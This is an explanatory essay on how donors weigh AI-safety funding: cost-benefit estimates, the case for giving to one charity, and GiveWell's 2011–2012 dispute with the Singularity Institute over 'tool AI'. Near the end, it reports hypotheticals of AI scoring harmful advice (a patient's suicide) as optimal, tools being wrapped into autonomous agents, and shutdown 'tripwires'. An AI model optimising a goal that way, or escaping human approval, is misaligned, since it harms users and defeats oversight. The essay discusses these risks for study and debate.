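The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used the methods governments apply to road safety and pollution. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of national income a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% was justified even if future generations were given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its income to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19.

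These results support far more government spending, but they don't show where a donor should give. In the discussion of Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), which summarised Jones's paper, an objector pointed out that GiveWell's charities save lives about 2,000 times more cheaply than the $10 million standard. A safety programme could therefore be an excellent investment for the United States but a poor one for a donor who could buy bed nets for people in Africa instead.

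Using what he thought were very conservative assumptions, Hazem estimated that an extra early-career safety researcher does as much good each year as a few million dollars given to GiveWell's charities. If that means $3 million, and employing the researcher costs $200,000 a year, each dollar spent on the researcher does 15 times as much good as a dollar given to those charities. Hazem put their cost of saving a life at $4,000, so the equivalent for the researcher is about $270 a life, roughly 2,000 times Salamon's estimate of 12.5 cents.

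Hazem also allowed for AI's effect on the value of the alternative, malaria nets. If AI goes well and soon ends malaria, a child whom a donor saves today might have survived anyway. If AI kills everyone in ten years, the child gains only ten years of life. Both possibilities make nets less valuable to someone who expects powerful AI soon.

Six weeks later, he reported errors in his inputs. He had attributed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters whose actual estimate was 25%, and had cited a forecast that did not exist. He suspected that he had failed to check a number while using Claude to find sources. The correct figure would make his result about 33 times higher if nothing else changed. But he thought other inputs were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what a sceptic's assumptions imply.

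Donors have no equivalent of GiveWell to check such figures for them. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker, gave some reasons in the discussion of *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* in September 2025. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and an election can sharply reduce the value of an organisation that works with one party. GiveWell can rely on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, published his old review of ways to set a cost-effectiveness threshold for grants as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), but said he no longer thought such an effort worthwhile, given the peculiarities of the institutions that fund the field.

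### When the people at risk are already alive

In 2003 Bostrom applied his argument to someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of 6 billion people. He judged this a disaster roughly as large as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not automatically come first. For most of the following decade, the claim that AI risk outweighed everything else depended heavily on counting future generations.

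That changed as more supporters came to think there was well over a 1% chance that AI would kill people now alive. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. They add that longtermism would require more than voters could accept, since it implies reducing the risk even if the present generation has to make extreme sacrifices.

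The newer version of the argument is easier to accept, because it doesn't depend on any view about people who don't yet exist and still holds if Thorstad's criticisms are correct. But it no longer includes the astronomical numbers that made the details of a project seem unimportant. In the worked example, lowering the chance of success from 1% to 0.1% is enough for nets to do more good per dollar.

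Delay also matters more to a donor who counts only people alive today. Bostrom noted that somebody who cares about existing people has a reason to want advanced technology quickly, since it might keep them alive. About 60 million people die each year. If safe AI would prevent all those deaths at once, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which saves 80 million people, would be worth a delay of about 16 months. If it would prevent a tenth of them, the same cut would be worth a delay of about 13 years. For someone who counts all future people, Bostrom put the acceptable delay at over 10 million years. A donor who cares only about the living therefore has less reason to pay for a campaign to halt AI for decades than for research that makes it safer without slowing it down.

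## The argument for giving to one cause only

The economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all*, a column for the online magazine Slate, that donors should give everything to the charity they judge best if they care about the people they help and their gifts are small compared with the charities' budgets. By his argument, a donor who meets these conditions and decides that AI safety does more good per dollar than other causes should not also give to cancer research or the local food bank, even if they want to.

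### Landsburg's reasoning

Landsburg compared CARE, which fights hunger, with the American Cancer Society. Someone who gives $100 to CARE has judged that the money does more good there. If they have another $100 tomorrow, they should give that to CARE too, because hunger is such a large problem that the first gift has hardly reduced it. A donor who gives the second $100 to the American Cancer Society is acting as though the first had solved hunger.

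Landsburg also imagined a donor who plans to give $100 to CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, then learns that Landsburg himself is giving $100 to CARE. Few donors would respond by skipping CARE and giving to the American Cancer Society right away. But Landsburg's $100 buys as much food as the donor's, so if his gift is no reason to switch charities, the donor's own gift isn't one either.

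Landsburg suspected that people spread their gifts because they enjoy being able to say they helped ten charities. An experiment by the economist Clair Null partly supports him. Null had 200 donors divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities, which attracted matching money at different rates. Most gave to several charities with similar missions even when the rates were unequal, and so lost matching money worth 25% of their gifts. Null concluded that two-thirds of the donors who split their gifts did so for the pleasure of giving, and the rest mostly because they disliked risk.

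Landsburg's argument requires only that the donor judge that the next dollar does more good at CARE. A common objection is that supporting CARE doesn't mean caring less about people with cancer, but the argument doesn't assume that it does. But a donor who cannot say whether feeding a hungry child is worth more or less than treating a cancer patient cannot make the judgement it requires, so the argument gives them no reason to prefer one charity to a mixture.

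### The mathematics

Suppose that three charities have budgets x₁, x₂ and x₃, and that U(x₁, x₂, x₃) measures the good they do between them. A donor adds gifts g₁, g₂ and g₃, which sum to a fixed amount. If the gifts are small,

U(x₁ + g₁, x₂ + g₂, x₃ + g₃) ≈ U(x₁, x₂, x₃) + m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + m₃g₃.

Here m₁ is the marginal value of money at the first charity, meaning the good that one more dollar does there, and m₂ and m₃ are the marginal values at the other two. These are the partial derivatives of U. The formula is a first-order approximation because it treats each marginal value as constant over the size of the gift. The donor can't change what the charities already have, so they do the most good by giving the whole amount to the charity with the largest m. If one charity does five units of good per dollar and another does four, each dollar moved from the first to the second does one less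 unit of good.

The LessWrong post *On Charities and Linear Utility* (2011) examined the approximation and pointed out that a gift can be tiny relative to a charity's budget and still change the charity's marginal value, if that value falls fast enough. The author accepted a simpler test suggested by a reader: the gift must not push the best charity's marginal value below that of the second best.

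The same discussion covered charities that make each other more useful. Suppose a research group and a group that explains its findings to politicians each have $1 million, and the good they do is proportional to the product of their budgets. Splitting $1,000 equally between them would do only 0.025% more good than giving it all to one. Another reader raised the example of polio, where the money that finishes off the disease brings a huge benefit and any money after that brings none. But small donors rarely know whether their gift will complete the job, so they can only consider the chance that it will, and each dollar they give has about the same chance.

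### A worked example

Suppose that two charities, A and B, each start with $1 million, and that the good they do is

2 ln(x) + ln(y),

where x is A's budget, y is B's and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each extra dollar at a charity do less good than the one before. The marginal values are 2/x at A and 1/y at B, so the first dollar does twice as much good at A.

| Donor's budget | Best division | Good added by the best division | Good added by giving all to A | Good added by giving half to each |
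|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | All to A | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 |
| $1 million | All to A | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.216 |
| $2 million | $1.67 million to A, $0.33 million to B | 2.249 | 2.197 | 2.079 |

A donor with $1 million should give it all to A. That brings A's budget to $2 million against B's $1 million, at which point the last dollar does as much good at A as it would at B (2/2 = 1/1). A donor with more than $1 million should keep A's budget at twice B's. For example, a donor with $2 million brings the combined budget to $4 million, so A should end with $2.67 million and B with $1.33 million.

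Even this donor loses only about 2% by giving everything to A, compared with about 8% by splitting the money equally. Not diversifying can therefore be a smaller mistake than diversifying in the wrong proportions.

The ranking depends on how much the charities already have. If A had started with $3 million, its marginal value would have been two-thirds of B's, and the donor with $1,000 should have given to B. The size of the difference between the charities also matters. If A were only 1% better than B at the start, a donor should switch to B after giving A $10,000, though choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

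Landsburg's argument assumes that a donor's gift is small relative to the charity's income. This was not true of Peter Thiel's gifts to the early Singularity Institute, which made up 36% to 50% of what it raised in one year. If the Institute's usefulness grew with the logarithm of its income, his last dollar did 50% to 64% as much good as his first. He should then have given some of his money to an alternative that initially looked 70% as good. The assumption did hold for a donor who gave $100, which changed the Institute's income by about one part in 5,000.

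### Uncertainty, and why investors diversify

Many donors split their money between charities because they don't know which is best. Landsburg replied that a donor's judgement about which is best already takes that uncertainty into account. If a donor with $10,000 thinks there is a 60% chance that the money would save three lives at A and one at B, and a 40% chance of the reverse, the expected number of lives saved is 2.2 at A and 1.8 at B.

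| | If A is better (60%) | If B is better (40%) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| All to B | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Half to each | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Splitting guarantees two lives but saves fewer on average. Being unsure lowers the expected advantage of A without removing it.

Some LessWrong readers objected that investors also want the highest expected return and still diversify. Investors live on their savings, and losing the last half would hurt them far more than losing the first half, so a safer portfolio can be worth a lower average return. This reason doesn't apply to donors, because the third life a donor saves matters as much as the first. Landsburg also noted that a person can buy all the technology shares they need, but no ordinary donor can give enough to meet the need for food.

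### How the argument reached AI safety donors

Yudkowsky discussed related ideas in two LessWrong essays in 2009. *Money: The Unit of Caring* urged readers to give money instead of spare time. A lawyer who serves soup for an hour could instead work an extra hour and pay somebody else to serve it for five hours. The essay starts from the principle that a rational agent divides its resources so that moving a dollar from one use to another would gain nothing. This principle bears on the choice of charity, although the essay does not argue for choosing only one. If the world's charitable money were divided this way, it would not matter where a small donor gave. It isn't, so some places for the next dollar are better than others.

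A day later, in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, Yudkowsky separated the motives for giving. "Fuzzies" are warm feelings and "utilons" are units of good done. He advised an imaginary new billionaire to buy fuzzies by anonymously giving $10,000 to a student about to drop out, and to buy status by giving $100,000 to a fashionable prize. The rest should go to the charity that does the most expected good per dollar, until the next dollar is expected to do more good at another charity. The $2 million donor in the worked example followed the same rule, which allows the very rich to fund more than one charity. Yudkowsky suggested spending at least 20 times as much on utilons as on fuzzies.

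The argument led to a dispute over a small gift during the 2010 to 2011 fundraising drive. After the donor mentioned the gift in the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* discussion, a reader cited Landsburg and replied that the only appropriate gifts to the Institute were nothing or everything. Others objected that a small gift might be somebody's whole charity budget, as it was for this donor, who had never given to any other organisation. Another reader pointed out that a less effective gift still does good. If £100 would produce 200 units of good at the best charity and 100 at the second best, giving to the second best wastes an opportunity but isn't pointless.

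Some donors knew the argument and split their money anyway. One gave $15 each to the Institute, the health charity VillageReach and the online school Khan Academy, because diversifying felt more comfortable. Another gave the Institute $500 and planned to give more to SENS, which funds research on ageing. That donor had the impression that even Yudkowsky was torn between the two. A critic doubted that LessWrong readers could have happened to find the most efficient charity in the world without researching the alternatives. Landsburg's argument doesn't help donors find that charity, because it applies only once they have ranked their options. It also makes a bad ranking more harmful, because all the money goes to the charity ranked first.

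### Risk aversion

The philosopher Lara Buchak has the best-developed defence of splitting as a response to risk. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving*, she argues that a dislike of risk can be a good reason to divide money between charities. Her theory lets a person give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. If the worse outcome is L, and the better outcome H has probability p, the gamble is worth

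L + r(p)(H − L).

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. Someone who maximises expected value uses r(p) = p. A more cautious person might use r(p) = p². For that person, giving everything to A in the 60:40 example is worth 1 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.72 lives, less than the two lives that splitting guarantees. Splitting is better for anyone whose r(0.6) is below 0.5.

Buchak makes a similar case for people who dislike ambiguity, or not knowing the probabilities. Suppose the donor thinks A's chance of being better could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and judges each option by its worst case. Giving everything to A is then worth 1.8 expected lives, and everything to B 1.4, so splitting is again the better choice.

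In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) replied that caution of this kind is reasonable only when people choose for themselves. Someone may turn down a good gamble with their own money, but a donor who turns one down when other people's welfare is at stake should expect to help fewer people. This seems right in the 60:40 example. A child who could be reached equally well by either charity, and who doesn't know which is better, would want the donor to give everything to A.

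The donor may also be avoiding risk to their own record rather than to the people they help. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people survive a disaster.

| | Survivors if heads | Survivors if tails |
|---|---|---|
| No gift | 100 | 0 |
| Gift to charity C | 200 | 100 |
| Gift to charity D | 110 | 210 |

A gift to C is certain to save 100 people, while a gift to D saves either 10 or 210. A donor who wants to be sure of making a large difference will choose C. But the total number of survivors is equally likely to be 100 or 200 if the donor gives to C, and 110 or 210 if the donor gives to D, so D offers better prospects overall.

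A donor could instead be cautious about how the world turns out, and value help most when things are going badly. This may change which charity is best, but it seldom justifies splitting a small gift. Such a gift hardly alters how well the world is doing, so the donor's last dollar is worth about as much as the first and should go to the same charity.

### Moral uncertainty

Donors can also be unsure what matters. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe Jane, who is giving away her fortune. One moral theory she finds plausible favours deworming pills for children far away, and another favours local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that she should divide the money in proportion to her confidence in each theory, so if she is 70% confident in the first, 70% of the money should go to deworming.

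The most popular rival approach treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. It multiplies the value of an action under each theory by the donor's confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. For a small donor, this again leads to a single charity, though sometimes not the one that the donor's favourite theory ranks highest. The AI project described earlier has a 0.1% chance of working. For $10,000, it saves 0.8 lives in expectation if only living people count, and a million if 10¹⁶ future people count too. Bed nets save about 1.8 for the same amount. A donor who is 90% sure that only living people count would still give everything to the AI project, because 10% of a million is 100,000. Dividing the money in proportion to the donor's confidence in each theory would send 90% of it to bed nets.

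Under proportional splitting, an unlikely theory doesn't receive all the resources merely because it assigns enormous values. Splitting also avoids comparing units of value between theories, for which there is no agreed method. However, Kaczmarek and his co-authors show that it can't be a complete rule, because it gives no guidance when a choice can't be divided, such as whether to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save two.

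Splitting a gift can also waste all of it. In another of their cases, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which more happy people make the world better and a theory on which creating people is gravely wrong. On the first theory, she should fund a fertility programme that leads to two extra births, and on the second, contraception that prevents two. If she divides her money equally between them, the programmes cancel out. On both theories, funding bed nets would be better than achieving nothing, but on each theory its own programme is a better use of half the money than bed nets, whatever happens to the other half.

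Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that Jane imagine a representative for each theory and ask what the representatives would agree on if they could bargain. Here they would settle on bed nets, so she should give everything to one charity after all. A donor torn between a campaign to halt AI and a group that wants to hasten its benefits has a similar problem, and might do better to fund safety research that both sides value.

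### Open Philanthropy's worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy divided its money using a related principle it called worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of positions on moral and factual questions, such as how much animals matter or how likely an AI catastrophe is. It divided its confidence among several worldviews and gave some resources to each. Kaczmarek and his co-authors find the rationale for this somewhat imprecise, and the principle as they describe it doesn't specify how much each worldview should get.

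A simpler reason for a funder as large as Open Philanthropy to diversify is that it can use up the best opportunities in a cause. But Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, argued that returns in the most promising causes probably don't fall fast enough to justify funding many of them. He thought large foundations should either focus on the few causes that are clearly best or measure where returns start to drop. A foundation can measure this by increasing its grants and watching whether the quality of new applicants declines.

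The principle of dividing money between causes doesn't transfer easily to small donors. A donor with $1,000 might think that 60% of the world's charitable money should go to one cause and 40% to another. If the first cause gets only 1% now, the donor brings the total closest to that division by giving it the full $1,000.

### Learning, membership and motivation

Donors can learn from the projects they fund. Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, argues that donors should concentrate on one charity if their options are large and can easily expand, but should diversify among small start-ups, because start-ups have steeply falling returns and funding several shows which kinds of project succeed. In *My 2025 donations (so far)*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2025) listed a series of gifts, what he had learned from them and what he was now doing differently. Snowden thinks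 that the best reasons for splitting apply mainly to large grantmakers. This is true of learning, because a grantmaker can follow a project closely and use the lesson in many later grants. Someone who gives $50 could learn as much by reading the charity's reports.

Some organisations also benefit from having many supporters. A group that lobbies politicians may have more influence if it can say that thousands of people fund it. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay on money, a volunteer for the Wikimedia Foundation said that the foundation sought many small donors over a few large ones to protect its editorial independence. But a donor usually needs to give only a token amount to count as a supporter. Someone with $1,000 could give $10 to each of five groups and still have 95% left for the best one.

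Donors who want to show support for every charity they like have a weaker case. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, argues in *Should you only donate to one charity* that liking a charity should mean wanting its mission to succeed, so the money should go to whichever organisation advances that mission best.

The journalist Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, attacked a different premise, Landsburg's assumption that the total a person gives is fixed. Salmon knew nobody for whom this was true. If supporting several charities makes someone more generous, splitting may do more good. Suppose a donor would give $1,000 to the best charity alone, or a larger sum divided equally between it and a charity half as effective. The divided gift does more good if it exceeds $1,333, which is about a third more, a large increase but not an absurd one.

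Snowden (2015) made a similar allowance for motivation in an earlier paper on risk aversion and altruism. He argued that a person making a single gift should choose one charity, but that someone who expects to give for many years might reasonably play safe at first, because a donor whose only charity fails may stop giving altogether. Yudkowsky's allowance of about 5% for warm feelings serves much the same purpose and diverts less money from the main charity than an equal split would.

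### Donors who reason alike

Landsburg's rule can go wrong when many people follow it at once. In the worked example, 2,000 donors with $1,000 each together have $2 million, as much as the largest donor. If they all give everything to A, together they make the mistake that the largest donor avoids. They would do better if each gave $833 to A and $167 to B, or if one in six gave everything to B and the rest gave everything to A.

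Readers of *On Charities and Linear Utility* answered that donors don't all give at once. Once A has received $1 million, later donors can see that B is now the better choice. This works if charities publish up-to-date totals, but fundraising drives compress giving into a short period. MIRI received nearly a third of the donations to its 2025 drive on 31 December, too quickly for most of those donors to respond to one another. Even then, the loss may be small. It is about 2% in the example, and zero if the donors together have less than $1 million.

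A more worrying problem is that many donors could make the same mistake. One reader feared that if the argument led everyone to give to the Singularity Institute, the institute could absorb enormous resources and still turn out to be entirely mistaken. Others replied that donors differ in their values and their views of the evidence, so even if each chose only one charity, together they would still support many. This is a good answer for the public as a whole, but a weaker one for a community whose members read the same websites and trust the same advisers.

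### Choosing a cause and choosing an organisation

Landsburg's examples were hunger and cancer, but his mathematics also applies to individual charities, and it can give a different answer for charities than for causes. Unless a donor is both extremely wealthy and extremely generous, their gifts won't turn the most important cause in the world into the second most important (Econlib, 2008). A single organisation can run out of good uses for money much sooner.

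In 2011 the distinction between giving to one cause and giving to one organisation hardly mattered for AI safety, because the Singularity Institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to the problem. It matters now because a gift of $1 million could more than double a small group's budget, even though it is less than 0.1% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects the field's funders to give in 2026. If a donor with $1 million finds four groups that could each use another $300,000 well, they should probably give $300,000 to each of the best three and the remaining $100,000 to the fourth. Splitting the gift among four organisations within one cause in this way is consistent with Landsburg's reasoning.

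Most donors give far less and can usually choose one organisation as well as one cause. The exceptions are very small projects, since even $10,000 can cover the whole of a typical small grant. Donors who don't trust themselves to choose can give everything to a pooled fund. Landsburg advised against doing this through United Way, which raises money for hundreds of American charities, because he thought a donor must surely consider some of them worthier than others. A LessWrong reader who otherwise agreed with him thought this was plainly wrong, arguing that it makes perfect sense to let a fund choose if the people running it share the donor's values and know more about the charities.

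## GiveWell's criticism and how it changed the case to donors

Many donors who want to support only the best charity rely on the charity evaluator GiveWell to compare charities. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky examined the Singularity Institute in 2011, and in 2012 he advised donors not to give to it.

### Why the Institute was hard to evaluate

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, Karnofsky later described their criteria as "proven, cost-effective, scalable". Good studies should show that a programme works, the programme should do a lot of good per dollar, and the charity should have room for more funding. Mosquito nets can meet all three criteria. Researchers can compare deaths in places with and without nets, divide the cost by the deaths averted, and work out how many more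 nets a charity could hand out.

An institute that hopes to make a future AI safe can't offer this kind of evidence. The catastrophe it worries about would happen once or not at all, and if it never happened, it would be hard to tell whether a research paper had helped. In July 2010 a reader of GiveWell's blog pointed out that the problem did not suit GiveWell's standard method, and Karnofsky agreed. In September 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project that would consider charities of any kind. With no results to measure, Karnofsky had to judge the Institute by its arguments, people and plans.

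### "Hold" or "sell"

In February 2011 Karnofsky asked the Institute's staff whether substantially more money would let them do substantially more. They had no immediate plans for more money, but Karnofsky's notes record some possible uses, which had little direct connection with making AI safe. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. The panel needed funding but might not operate under the Institute. The staff were also considering better living and working space, and wanted a small surplus for conferences and promising recruits.

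Karnofsky concluded that the Institute wasn't yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. He still asked whether it was a "hold", meaning that current donors should continue but nobody else should start, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give.

He did not choose between them in the interview. He accepted that AI could be an existential risk but doubted that the Institute's work would help. Because he knew little about AI research, he gave little weight to his own doubts and more to the fact that few impressive people endorsed the Institute's mission. He asked for achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications or commercially successful inventions.

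The staff called this a fair view for an outsider and said they were trying to publish in academic journals. They also told Karnofsky about Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas, found none and become a donor. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

### The exchange with Tallinn

The two men spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, exchanged emails until late June, and later made the conversation public (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn thought the Institute's most important contribution was pointing out the problem. He also wanted it to develop safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved abnormally. But he said the Institute seemed to have enough funding for what it was already doing, so even its most prominent new supporter gave donors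 little reason to fund more of its existing work.

Karnofsky compared building safety tools so early to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He compared the situation to having a terminal illness, where an uncertain search for a cure is better than doing nothing. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the danger well enough to work on it, and said that people who try to defuse a bomb without knowing what it looks like might set it off.

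Most of the emails were about what Karnofsky called a "Google Maps" AI. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that a far more powerful AI could work in much the same way:

1. The user gives the program a goal.
2. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action.
3. It scores the outcomes against the goal.
4. It reports the best action, and the user decides whether to take it.

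Karnofsky agreed that a greedy or malicious person could use such a program to seize power, but thought they would ignore the Institute's safety research anyway. Tallinn replied that a trivial extra program could turn the adviser into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the best action and carrying out the answer. Competition would encourage developers to do this, since waiting for human approval wastes time.

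By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about probabilities. In Tallinn's summary, Karnofsky was at least 99% confident that the first AI of this power would only give advice, would have no harmful side effects and would not be used to create a more dangerous kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky called the summary close enough, though not exact. He thought it most likely that specialised AI programs would make the Institute's research obsolete before anyone built a general one.

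Tallinn was right about the pressure to build agents. The popular chatbots of the early 2020s mainly answered questions, as Karnofsky would have expected, but developers soon enabled them to act, and evaluators such as METR now test AI agents.

### The objections about AI

In May 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. Amodei and Cari Tuna, later one of the field's largest donors, were among those who reviewed the draft. Karnofsky took his doubts about AI more seriously after putting them to many of the Institute's supporters and hearing no convincing answer. That summer, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012) dealt mainly with one objection, and *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), by the Institute's executive director, went through the whole post.

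The Institute wanted to design a "Friendly" AI, whose goals matched human values, but Karnofsky argued that such an AI would still be dangerous. He imagined that the Institute had succeeded, had a formal argument that the AI was safe, and had asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. He reasoned that the argument might contain a mistake, its definition of safety might leave something out, or the AI might misunderstand the world, and that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them as they go.

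Muehlhauser agreed that the task was very hard and suggested several more ways it could fail, but thought that not trying would be worse. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. This is a reasonable challenge to Karnofsky's figure, although it doesn't show that the true risk is low.

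**The Institute ignored "tool AI".** This was Karnofsky's name for the Google Maps design. A tool calculates the best action and explains it to the user, whereas an agent takes the action itself. He thought tools were safer and that most software already worked this way. He argued that by assuming advanced AI would be an agent, the Institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach. A tool could also help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make the Institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

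Yudkowsky answered that the idea only sounds simple in English. No program can examine every possible plan, so it must take shortcuts, and its users may be unable to check the result. In an example he took from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the AI replies that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost, so the AI's scoring rates the advice as perfect. Avoiding such failures would require the same specialists that the Institute hoped to hire. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a lot of software acts without asking anyone, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares in microseconds.

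In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky used AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal AI, to make his proposal more precise. The program would print its plan in readable form and answer questions about the consequences, and people would adjust its aims until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI only predicts what its sensors will register, and that nobody would know how to read its internal picture of the world or give it an aim about anything beyond its sensors. Muehlhauser objected that even if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh could build an agent.

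Karnofsky thought the scenario the Institute feared was too specific. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant at more than 90%. Specialised AI might transform the world first, or programmers might find that they couldn't make a system intelligent without also making it helpful. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute's case required only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they might not do what people want, and that early research could improve the odds of a good outcome. It didn't depend on one kind of AI or on a sudden leap in ability. Karnofsky answered that an organisation with such a broad mission has to be more impressive, because donors have no definite product to judge it by.

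Taken literally, Karnofsky's two estimates imply less than a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that the Institute's theory would matter and that an AI built on it would turn out well. Some donors would accept those odds given the stakes, but Karnofsky would not, partly for the reasons behind his Bayesian adjustment of uncertain estimates. He also thought that the Institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase it.

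### The objections about the organisation

The Institute conceded much more here. The table sets Karnofsky's criticisms beside Muehlhauser's replies.

| Criticism | Reply | Conceded? |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute had not argued its case clearly | It lacked the people and money to write up every argument | Mostly |
| It had few impressive endorsements, and even Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil seemed to disagree with its views | It had not tried very hard to get them | Yes |
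| It avoided tests of its ability and had few measurable goals | Commercial products would be a distraction, but it should test itself where it could | Partly |
| Its staff thought themselves unusually rational, without good evidence | Rationality is a weak predictor of success, but staff had often overestimated their own | Partly |
| It spent most of its time on work other than AI research | It first had to find enough supporters and money for a research team | No |
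| The 2009 theft was a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and the Institute had not explained it properly in public | It had won court judgments for the full amount, and at least three staff now checked the accounts | Yes |

In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser disagreed with Yudkowsky's argument that the Institute's recent improvements would have been impossible without more funding. A donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping cost little, he argued, and were all covered in a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. He wrote that the real obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality". When he became executive director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

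This is strong evidence that donors had good reason to be cautious in early 2011, because it came from the person now asking them for money. Muehlhauser believed the Institute had since improved enough to deserve their support.

Karnofsky thought that withholding donations would do more for the Institute's mission than giving, because it would give the Institute a reason to improve. He suggested that people determined to reduce existential risk put their money in a donor-advised fund until better options appeared. He did not think that caring about a cause was a good reason to support an organisation merely because nobody else worked on it. Muehlhauser replied that reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, since it already had supporters, staff and hard-won experience. He added that organisational improvements cost money but don't excite donors. Karnofsky had allowed for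 some of this, saying that the case for giving the Institute some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had.

### What changed in the appeals

The Institute had begun many of its reforms before Karnofsky published his criticism. Muehlhauser arrived as a researcher in September 2011 and became executive director that November. By May 2012 the Institute had a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a public list of research problems and records of what its major projects cost. Karnofsky's questions in 2011 may have encouraged these changes. He was still dissatisfied in January 2012, when he wrote on GiveWell's blog that the Institute now implied it could use more money but had shown no interest in spelling out how.

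The winter 2012 appeal was more informative. The Singularity Institute told donors that it had achieved most of the goals in its August 2011 strategic plan, produced 11 research publications and hired two researchers. In the coming months it planned to publish ebooks, more papers and a series of articles on open problems, and to try to recruit mathematicians for a research team. It gave no prices for these plans, so donors still couldn't tell what an extra $1,000 would pay for.

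In the same appeal, the Institute announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It had spent 12 years largely on building a community, and said it would put a much larger share of its money into research in 2013. It had sold the Singularity Summit, and a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over its training courses.

This change addressed Karnofsky's complaint that the Institute's activities did not match its goals. Muehlhauser gave other reasons for it in an October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky, Amodei and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt (MIRI, 2013). He did not expect anyone else to make the necessary technical progress, and he had found that technical work attracted more capable people and more academic interest than strategy research. Karnofsky still wanted to know whether the technical problems were useful to work on and whether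 MIRI was reaching the right people. Steinhardt and Amodei questioned Yudkowsky's view that developers must design an AI for safety from the beginning. The Institute was now better run and more focused, but its visitors remained unsure that the research would help.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

Four years after his criticism, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from a sceptic to an advocate of work on AI risk. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that these experts ignored the Institute because they had strong arguments against it. But after he moved to San Francisco in 2013, people working in AI gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of seeming unserious, and often had no particular counterargument.

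The reception of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* affected Karnofsky most. Its message was close to the Institute's, so he had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher respond to the book with anything like his tool argument. Reports from a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico strengthened his new view.

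He also became less hopeful about tool AI. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning produced systems whose reasoning was hard to inspect, and his plan had relied on people being able to do so. He came to think the idea was more likely to prove unworkable, though he did not abandon it.

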